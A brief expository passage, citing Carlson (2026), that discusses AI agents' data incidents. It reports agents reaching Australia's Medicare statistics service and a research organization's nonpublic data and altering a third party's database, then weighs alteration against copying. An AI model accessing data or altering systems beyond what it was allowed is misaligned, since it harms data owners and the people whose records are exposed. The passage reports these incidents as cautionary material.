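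Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, lists both kinds of effect among the year's incidents. AI agents accessed Australia's Medicare statistics reporting service and a research organization's nonpublic data, and they altered a third party's database. The alteration fits the scale more easily, but it isn't necessarily worse. A company with a good backup can restore a database, but it may never be sure that every copy taken of its customers' records has been deleted.
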